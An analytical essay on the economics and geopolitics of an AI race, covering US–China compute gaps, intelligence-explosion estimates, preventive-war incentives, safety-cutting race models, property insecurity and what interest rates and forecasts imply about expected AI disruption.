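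Construction limits how fast the leader can pull away. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) finds that buildings at one of China's largest AI data centres took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a leader has 1.8 times the capacity of a rival six months behind. For the same lead to give it 64 times the capacity, the economy would have to be able to duplicate its factories within weeks, or progress would have to need no new buildings.

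### When software improves itself

Better software is progress of that second kind. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their own software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth summarise whether this could happen in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research they can do per day. Each doubling of the research total takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AIs work 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long.

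| r | Time for each doubling of total research | If the first takes a year, the fifth takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | 21 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 7 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 1 month |

Progress gradually slows to a halt if r is below 1. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until the software approaches a physical limit or r falls.

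In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back.

Assadi is more sceptical about the data. The lowest estimate of r for AI is also the most reliable, because it comes from a chess program whose developers' contributions are all on record. Other estimates rely on figures such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. In other fields with good records, such as soybean yields, r is typically below 1, though for semiconductors it may be between 2.5 and 5. Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that r for AI has recently been above 1.

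Assadi puts the chance of an actual explosion at only 5–10%, because past progress came while chips and data were growing too. In an explosion, the chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. An AI can discover new facts about chess by playing against itself, but it can't learn geography that way.

The shortage of chips could matter a great deal, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, a million AI researchers will still get only 100 results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Extra researchers easily make up for them in the paper's main model, but hardly help at all in a second model, which accounts for experiments growing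 along with the best AI systems. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments to predict what will work in large ones, which nobody outside the companies has the data to settle.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a much higher estimate than Assadi's, with an explosion in 49% of its simulations. Tadepalli drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, and requires two kinds of progress for an explosion. AIs must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will hold up the research. They must also get more research out of each chip, or the same chips will be spread too thinly over the growing number of tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for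 the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happens in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli's figure and Assadi's conflict less than they appear, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which are a large part of why Assadi is doubtful. An explosion doesn't seem to have started yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates that an explosion would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research effort by about 15%, and its rough estimate of the actual gain is still lower. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains are below the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close.

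As an explosion went on, a fixed delay would leave a follower further behind. A follower three months behind would face a leader 1.2 times as advanced while software doubled yearly, twice as advanced once it doubled every three months, and eight times as advanced once it doubled monthly. But a software lead is also the easiest kind to steal. A thief who copied the leader's model weights halfway through the explosion would erase a lead of months in an afternoon, so the reward for theft would grow with the lead.

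### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads among American developers are short, since first place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands after weeks or months.

Chinese developers are further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that the gap, previously three to six months, has grown to as much as nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American developers block distillation. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

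The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about 6.5 months, even though American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports the institute's estimate that such an advantage would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation, in which developers copy a rival model's answers through ordinary accounts. If that is right, distillation has halved the American lead. In a faster world with monthly doubling, a 13-month lead would amount to a factor of about 8,000, and a 6.5-month lead to a factor of about 90.

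At present speeds, a 6.5-month lead matters much less. The cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, so a developer that trailed the cheapest models by 6.5 months would pay about four times as much for the same score. Even that disadvantage hasn't driven Chinese developers out of the market. Heffernan notes that their models have often been the most used on OpenRouter, because they are cheap and anyone can download them.

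The gap in hardware is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and inferred from that how much power the computers could use. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The likely range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

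In August 2024, the world's largest AI data centre had about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. Huawei's site reached that level two years later, which puts China two years behind by this measure, while Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. One site is an imperfect measure of a country, but Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's.

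Chips and memory hold Huawei back more than electricity does. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Huawei's, and reports that Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow but not close this decade. Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. If progress comes to depend on experiments that need huge numbers of chips, the two-year gap in hardware will matter more than the shorter gap in models.

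### Why the side falling behind might strike

A race can make property insecure before anyone has won it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Each of two evenly matched sides can then expect 40% of the original total from fighting, but a side whose opponent has a 95% chance of winning can't bargain for more than 24%. If two powers are evenly matched today and both know that one of them will soon have that 95% chance, the one that expects to fall behind would do better to fight now than to bargain later.

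Both sides would rather split everything equally for ever than fight now, but nobody could make the stronger side keep that promise later. The stronger side could hand over all of today's output as compensation. But if 90% of the total value is still to come, the weaker side would get at most 10% plus 24% of the remaining 90%, or about 32%. It can expect 40% from attacking immediately, so it attacks. The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of commitment problem in 1995.

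Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether states would fight such a preventive war over AI. States have attacked rivals that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, which gives some reason to expect it. AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge, because states can't count software the way they count missiles. But politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They think the danger would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also argue that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be more likely to end in war during an AI race.

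Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead, for instance in cyberwarfare, into a decisive one, which would give rivals a reason to act or threaten to act before that happens. Rivals would be less tempted to strike if they believed the leader couldn't disarm them. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, but this would help only if governments were convinced of it.

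The same reasoning applies to milder kinds of seizure. A government that expects a company to become too powerful to regulate has a reason to nationalise it while it still can. A competitor has a reason to steal a model before the leader's own AI makes its computers impossible to break into. In both cases, the leader's hazard rate may be highest just before others lose the ability to act against it.

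### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Because the Americans expected their monopoly to end, they were the side with a reason to strike early. They never attacked the Soviet Union, though some people said openly that they had reason to, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening it with war while the monopoly lasted.

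The United States tried to settle control of atomic weapons by agreement, but ran into the commitment problem because neither it nor the Soviet Union would trust the other to act second. In 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority, but would give up its own bombs only once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

The nuclear monopoly also did not give the United States control over its rival. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the Americans responded by flying in food and coal. They had few bombs for most of the period, and the Soviet army could have responded to a nuclear attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Spying also helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet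 bomb closely copied it.

A four-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever built therefore did not become permanent. This is reassuring about preventive war but weaker evidence about AI, because bombs, unlike AI, can't help design their successors. In an economy that doubles every 20 years, a four-year lead makes the leader only about 15% larger than a follower growing at the same rate. If both economies doubled every three months, the same lead would make the leader about 65,000 times larger.

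### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Competitors who never attack each other can still make a race dangerous by neglecting safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

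The enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. More teams and more enmity reduce safety, while a higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

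With e at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble on less safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up just enough safety to stay in front. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. Adding teams reduces the risk in one case, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble. Reducing enmity helps in every case. With five teams that know nothing about skill, halving enmity cuts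 the risk from 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI decides everything, so their model is not evidence for that assumption. It does show that believing in a winner-take-all race can be dangerous even if the belief is false.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe steps also paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback for anyone who won or tied. The experiment's planned tests found no effects. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

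A later analysis of the data suggested that players were more likely to choose the unsafe step if their opponent had just done so, and that those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The effect of the opponent's last move was consistent, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

Some industry leaders hope to use part of their lead to make AI safer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States could pause for about six and a half months before China caught up. As AI improves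 faster, each month of that lead becomes more valuable and harder to give up.

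## What insecurity does to planning and investment

A developer that expects to lose its lead has a reason to hurry, but insecure property gives owners a reason to hurry only under some kinds of risk. If thieves or governments are more likely to take a slow investment before it pays off, quick profits look better and patient investors should gradually lose out. A risk that threatens quick and slow investments equally gives impatient owners no advantage.

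### Who gets rich when property is secure

In a secure market, wealth tends to flow to people who save a lot and predict well. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, calculate who wins in a market where traders live forever, can bet on any event and never lose anything to theft. Each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

Here β is what a dollar next year is worth to the trader today. The sum runs over all possible events and measures how far the trader's probabilities q are from the true ones p. Any trader whose index is below the highest ends up with almost nothing.

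A patient trader can end up richer than one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose two traders bet every year on a fair coin. One knows that the coin is fair and values next year's dollar at 95 cents. The other wrongly thinks that heads comes up 60% of the time, but values next year's dollar at 98 cents and so saves more. The mistake costs the second trader about 2.0% a year, but the extra saving gains 3.1%, so the second trader eventually owns nearly everything. The price of a bet that pays $1 on heads then settles near 60 cents on the dollar and stays there, even though the coin is fair.

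The result changes if traders can't bet on everything. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example in which an asset doubles in value each period while an optimist expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of this error, and a better-informed trader can't bet against it. If the two start with equal wealth, the better-informed trader has less than 2% of the total after ten periods.

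Fast growth also changes who wins, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Suppose one trader will save only if the annual return is at least 1% plus two points for every point of growth in their spending. Another requires 5% plus one point for every point of growth. If the economy grows at 2%, the first requires 5% and the second 7%, so the first saves more and wins. At 10% growth, the first requires 21% and the second 15%, so the second wins. An AI that valued its millionth paperclip as much as its first would not have this reason to spend early, which could be a large advantage in a fast-growing economy.

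Volatility favours owners who adapt quickly, even if property is secure. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian learning algorithms with ones that assume less about the market. A Bayesian algorithm starts with a list of possible models of the market and shifts its bets towards those that predict best. If the true model is on the list, it drives out the algorithms that assume less. But if every model on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian algorithm loses everything. It can also do very badly after a single change in how the market works, because by then it has almost ruled out the model it needs.

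### Births, deaths and patience

Biologists and economists have asked a similar question about evolution. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) starts from estimates that people discount the future by as much as 12% to 20% a year. These rates are puzzling because only about 1% to 4% of hunter-gatherers died each year, depending on age, and the population hardly grew over the long run.

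If individuals die independently of one another, selection favours discounting future offspring at the population's growth rate plus its death rate. An animal that delays having offspring may die before it has them, and any it does have later will make up a smaller share of a growing population. With 2% annual growth and a 1% annual death rate, the favoured discount rate is 3% a year.

A higher death rate does not favour more impatience in this model. Suppose each animal has one offspring at age one and two more at age two. If 90% of animals of every age survive each period, the population grows by 80% a period. If only 50% survive, it doesn't grow at all. In both populations, one offspring now contributes as much to later generations as two offspring a period later. A higher death rate makes animals less likely to survive to reproduce later, but it also slows population growth, which makes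 delay less of a disadvantage, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Shared disasters slow growth further. A population that would double every period if nobody died stays the same size if half its members die each period. But if 90% survive in good periods and 10% in bad ones, and the two are equally common, it grows 1.8-fold in each good period and shrinks to a fifth in each bad one. After one of each, it is at 36% of its original size, even though average survival is still 50%.

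As long as these disasters hit all ages equally, they don't change the relative evolutionary value of having offspring now and having them later. They therefore lower population growth without lowering the discount rate, which ends up higher than the population growth rate and death rate combined. Robson and Samuelson think this could explain why people seem too impatient, because our ancestors may have adapted to long periods of growth that rare crashes wiped out.

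### Why the long project often still wins

The same reasoning applies to comparing investments. Suppose one project returns five times its cost after five years, and another returns 20% every year, which its owner reinvests. With continuous compounding, the long project grows at (ln 5)/5, or 32% a year, and the short one at ln 1.2, or 18% a year.

If every owner has a 30% annual hazard of losing everything, someone with a five-year project may well lose it before it pays, but someone with a series of one-year projects is just as likely to lose the accumulated profits. About 22% of each group still have their wealth after five years, and among them, those with long projects are still twice as rich as those with short ones. The long project does worse only if its owner's hazard is more than 14 percentage points higher than that of an owner with short projects.

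| Annual hazard | Average value of $1 after five years, long project | Average value of $1 after five years, short projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $2.49 |
| 30% for both | $1.12 | $0.56 |
| 20% for the long project, 5% for the short ones | $1.84 | $1.94 |

Insecurity gives owners a reason to spend their money instead of investing it. But an owner with a discount rate of 5% would give up the short project once the hazard passed 13%, and would keep investing in the long one until it reached 27%. Insecurity favours impatient owners when wealth that is tied up is in more danger than other wealth. Robson and Samuelson mention models of this kind, in which a hungry rival may seize a food source before its owner can use it.

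Owners who don't know how dangerous the world is may also plan further ahead than the average danger suggests. Suppose the hazard of losing an asset is either 5% or 50% a year, with equal probability. The chance of keeping the asset through the first year is 78%, equivalent to a hazard of 25%. But an owner who still has it after ten years is almost certainly in the safer world, where the hazard is only 5% a year.

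### Copies, and wealth that can move

An AI that can copy itself can protect against dangers that strike one place at a time by spreading its copies out. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI earn enough to double their number every year, and each data centre has a 30% chance of being destroyed in any year. If the copies are spread across many data centres with independent risks, there will be about 29,000 after ten years. If they always share one data centre, there is a 2.8% chance of about a million copies and a 97.2% chance of none. The average is the same, but the AI is far more likely to survive if its copies are spread out. Spreading them doesn't help against a danger that hits every data centre at once.

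Spare money protects a firm in a similar way. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner, who found that firms maximising the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually, because they pay out so much that a long enough run of losses ruins them. Firms that keep larger reserves have some chance of lasting forever.

Copying may also remove one biological reason for impatience. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, predicts a long-term real interest rate of ln 2 per human generation, or about 2% a year. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so a benefit to the child must be twice as large as a benefit to the parent to be worth the same in evolutionary terms. An exact copy inherits everything, so this reason for discounting disappears. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, therefore expected reproduction without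 sex to produce very patient and cautious investors.

Owners who fear seizure have reason to prefer wealth they can move quickly. An AI agent can send money abroad in seconds, but it can't move a power station. If a data centre's annual risk of seizure is 15 percentage points higher, investors will want an annual return 15 points higher. A $1 billion data centre might then have to earn $250 million a year instead of $100 million, so fewer will be built.

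Thieves may prefer the opposite targets. Hackers can steal cryptocurrency from another continent, but they can't steal a power station. Model weights are as easy to move as money, but that doesn't help a law-abiding company escape an export order. The safest form of wealth therefore depends on whom the owner has most reason to fear.

### Whether AI models are patient

Tests of AI models give mixed evidence about their patience. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 language models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, then worked out the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. Most models were fairly consistent, and newer ones were more so. In a smaller test of six models, differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation in these rates, while changing the user's name made almost no difference.

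*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports the opposite for most of the models it covers, which include small ones such as Qwen3-4B. Their choices didn't change in a regular way as the delay got longer or the later reward got bigger. Such a model doesn't really have a discount rate that selection could favour.

An operator can also tell a model how patient to be. When *EconEvals* gave 15 of the models an interest rate to use, each followed it with at least 90% accuracy on average. This makes the biological results a weak guide to AI. Evolution needs many generations in which offspring inherit their parents' patience, but a developer can change a model's patience in its next update.

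Blume and Easley's results may transfer better, because they depend on how wealth grows and not on genes. But wealth can shift slowly. An owner who starts with 1% of all wealth, and whose wealth grows three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, needs about 150 years to own half. In the meantime, the patience of AI agents will depend mostly on what their developers and owners choose.

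### How insecurity could feed on itself

Insecurity could still lead existing owners to act in ways that create more insecurity. Suppose an owner can spend $100 to fix a weakness in a computer system, which would prevent losses of $20 a year for as long as the owner keeps the system. With a discount rate of 5% and a 5% annual hazard of losing the system, the repair is worth $200, so the owner pays for it. At a hazard of 20%, the repair is worth only $80, so the owner is better off spending the money on something else.

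If many owners skip their repairs, attackers can take over the neglected systems and use them against everyone else. The economy could then be stable either with everyone making repairs and the hazard at 5%, or with no one making them and the hazard at 20%. Short horizons also give AIs less reason to respect one another's property, since a robber has less future income to lose.

Neglecting the repair makes sense only if owners expect the danger to last. If they expect a 50% hazard for one year and 5% afterwards, the repair is still worth about $131 today. If they expect two such years, it is worth only about $91, less than it costs. Owners also need a better use for the money, either spending it at once or moving it somewhere safer. If every other investment is equally exposed, a repair that returns 20% a year still beats an investment that returns 5%.

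### What could stop the spiral

Owners will pay more for protection as danger rises. With a discount rate of 5%, cutting the hazard from 20% to 5% raises an asset's value from four years of income to ten, so the owner would gain even if a security company took half of the income. Skaperdas and Syropoulos point out in *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange* that people with insecure property typically pay for lawsuits, monitoring or even weapons. This spending would be unnecessary if nobody stole, but it can keep the hazard from rising further.

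Wealth also shifts towards owners who are good at protecting it. Suppose half of all wealth faces a 20% hazard and half faces 5%, and both halves otherwise grow equally fast. After ten years, the safer owners hold 82% of the wealth that thieves have not taken. This lowers the average hazard from 12.5% to 7.7%, even though each owner's hazard is unchanged.

However, conflict can waste more when rivals care more about the future, as Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* Suppose two sides share an income of 100 a year and each spends 20 on weapons, which leaves each with 30. A war would have a one-time cost of 100 for each side, but the winner would get the whole income and need no more weapons. With even odds, each side can expect 50 a year after a war, or 20 more than now. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 400, more than the cost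 of the war, so both would rather fight. At 30%, it is worth only 67, so both prefer an armed peace.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested a related model in a laboratory experiment with people and confirmed that open conflict was more likely when the future mattered more. In such cases, the short horizons that insecurity creates would make war less likely.

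Impatience can also protect people from extortion. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) models farmers who grow wheat and sheriffs who demand a share of it. A farmer who refuses is punished later. If he would lose 10 bushels to the punishment, a farmer who values later bushels as much as present ones will give up as many as 10 to avoid it. One who values later bushels half as much will give up only 5. A sheriff who knows this demands less and spends less on the means of punishment.

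Impatient farmers make less profit from their crops because they invest less in them. With one set of numbers that fits the model, a patient farmer makes a profit of 0.25 bushels and an impatient one makes 0.19. But a sheriff can take 1.13 bushels from the patient farmer and only 0.28 from the impatient one, so impatient farmers do better once sheriffs make up more than about 7% of the people they meet.

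Selection makes the sheriffs more patient, because the weapons they buy now bring in payments later. Levine and colleagues point out that the reverse would be best for everyone, with patient farmers who invest a lot and impatient sheriffs who don't buy weapons. Impatience therefore limits extortion but also lowers production.

Impatience protects the farmers only if sheriffs can see it. It might be easier to detect in AI agents than in people, since an extortionist could test a copy of the same model thousands of times. But the tests wouldn't reveal private instructions from the agent's owner. An owner who told an agent never to give in to threats would need a way to prove it.

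## What interest rates and forecasts say about expected disruption

People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save. If many investors expected AI to bring either outcome, borrowers would have to pay them more interest to get loans. Long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, might therefore indicate what investors expect.

### Why good and bad futures both raise rates

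Economists summarise this reasoning in the Ramsey rule, shown here with a separate term for the risk of losing everything:

real interest rate = ρ + h + θg.

Here ρ is savers' impatience, h is the hazard rate, and g is the growth they expect in their own spending. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who has become twice as rich.

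*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) works through an example with ρ at 1% and θ at 1. If savers expect 1% growth and no disaster, the interest rate is 2%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate is 31%. It is also 31% if they expect 1% growth and a 29% annual hazard of extinction. A high rate would therefore show that investors expected something drastic, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

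A small chance of drastic change has little effect on long-term interest rates. If investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next decade, and otherwise expect 1%, the ten-year rate is only 3.0%, one percentage point higher than if they ruled out fast growth. With fast growth they would be about twenty times as rich, so the bond's payment would hardly matter to them. A 10% chance of that lowers the bond's price by about a tenth, which raises its yield by about one percentage point a year over ten years. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade has about the same effect. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an upheaval, but investors may still see a small chance of one.

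### Dangers that lower the rate

The hazard in the Ramsey rule is one that leaves the lender dead or the bond worthless. Other dangers make people want safe bonds more. Suppose there is a 5% chance of disaster next year, and keep the other numbers from the first example:

| What happens in the disaster | One-year real rate |
|---|---|
| No disaster is possible | 2.0% |
| Everyone dies | 7.1% |
| The government doesn't repay its bonds | 7.1% |
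| Savers lose half their income, but bonds pay in full | −2.9% |
| Savers lose half their income, and bonds pay half | 2.0% |

In the fourth case, the bond pays when its owner most needs the money, so savers will accept a loss in normal years to own it. Widespread fear that thieves or AIs would seize shares and land could push bond yields down, as long as investors still trusted the government to pay. If they also expected the government to default on part of its debt, the two effects could cancel out and leave yields unchanged.

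Volatility also lowers the interest rate. In this example, if annual growth in people's spending had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, the rate would be two percentage points lower than if growth were steady.

A winner-take-all economy could move interest rates either way. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which households that are richer when the technology arrives control more of the AI labour that replaces workers. Competition for that control raises one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if the people who buy safe bonds expect to gain little from AI, or to lose their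 wages to it.

### What bond prices show

To test whether growth and interest rates are linked in practice, Chow and colleagues used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. These show the real rate without an estimate of future inflation. The data go back to 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States, and also cover a dozen other countries. For a larger sample, they took the interest rates on ordinary bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts, which cover 89 countries, and an allowance for the risk of default.

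They then compared changes in real rates with changes in forecasts of ten-year growth. On average, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate, though estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point. But growth forecasts accounted for at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. No country's growth forecast was anywhere near 30%, so applying the estimate to such a boom extends it far beyond the data.

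The evidence on how people respond to danger comes mostly from individuals. Chow and colleagues cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60 years. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The result supports the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't show how a shared danger would affect a whole economy.

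In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues argued that low interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans mean either that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or that markets are badly underestimating it. Stock prices can't settle the question, because a company that built such an AI might not profit from it. The paper mentions that a government might seize the company, which would hold down its share price however powerful the AI was.

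Real rates have risen since then, though not by much. Haver Analytics, a data company, reports that the neutral real rate, which neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, averages roughly 1.2% across eleven advanced economies in 2026, the highest since before the 2008 financial crisis. This figure is an estimate, not the market price of a bond. The investment firm PIMCO found that expected real rates in American markets, measured over a five-year period starting five years later, rose by about one percentage point between January 2023 and mid-2026.

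AI may not be responsible for the rise. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about five points over half a century to changes in the supply of and demand for capital. Forces that large could easily hide a small effect from AI, but not a 30-point effect.

### Yields that fell on good news about AI

Long-term American bond yields fell after major AI model releases, though they should have risen if faster AI progress meant faster growth for everyone. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

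Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They didn't change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one release or controlled for other economic news. PIMCO found a similar pattern. Its measure fell by a total of about one point on 43 release days and rose by about two points on all other days combined.

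Read through the simplest model, these falls imply that the 30 releases together cut expected growth in spending by about 1.5 points a year, or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that good news about AI did either. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations:

- The gains go to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.
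- The gains go to rich households, which save most of them and so push interest rates down.
- Faster growth raises tax revenue and makes government debt safer.

The price of insurance against an American default barely moved around most of the releases, which counts against the last explanation. The first two explanations involve unequal gains. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a finding by Daniel Björkegren that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. This would make sense if investors thought closed models would concentrate the gains, though other differences between the models could explain it.

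Corporate bonds give a more direct test of expected insecurity. If investors thought AI progress would ruin companies or lead to confiscation, they would demand more extra yield to hold corporate bonds rather than government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found no such increase around releases that brought good news about AI, but they did find one around disappointing releases. However, these bonds come from companies with good credit ratings, and the extra yield might not reflect a fear that governments would default too.

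Even high prices for AI shares could reflect fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. They pay extra for these shares because they can't buy into private AI companies.

### Whether investors could be wrong

The bond market seems to react to new AI models, so it is harder to believe now than in 2023 that investors haven't noticed what AI could do. But traders can react to each release and still misjudge what the releases will lead to.

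Investors who do expect an upheaval may also struggle to profit from it. Suppose a fund bets against a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end. If the bond's yield rises by three percentage points, its price falls by 59% and the fund makes a large profit. But if the yield first falls by one point, the price rises by 35%, and the fund may have to close its bet at a loss years before the yield rises as it expected. Investors who expect extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to pay them. They could benefit only by borrowing and spending the money now, or by closing their bets at a profit if other investors become frightened early enough.

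A third possibility is that investors expect AI to have large effects, but gradually. If they expected it to raise growth from 2% to 4%, the relationship that Chow and colleagues estimated implies that real interest rates would rise by only about one percentage point.

Growth might also fail to make people feel richer. If people care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, growth that raises everyone's income equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps creating new things to want, such as a treatment for ageing that costs a year's income. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth can take many forms, so its effect on rates is unclear. These objections don't apply to the prospect of extinction, which should raise rates whatever people want to buy.

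### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

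The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 25% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The dates are for when the panel agrees, which could be some time after the technology arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised a report because readers objected that it confused forecasts of the panel's opinions with forecasts of AI itself.

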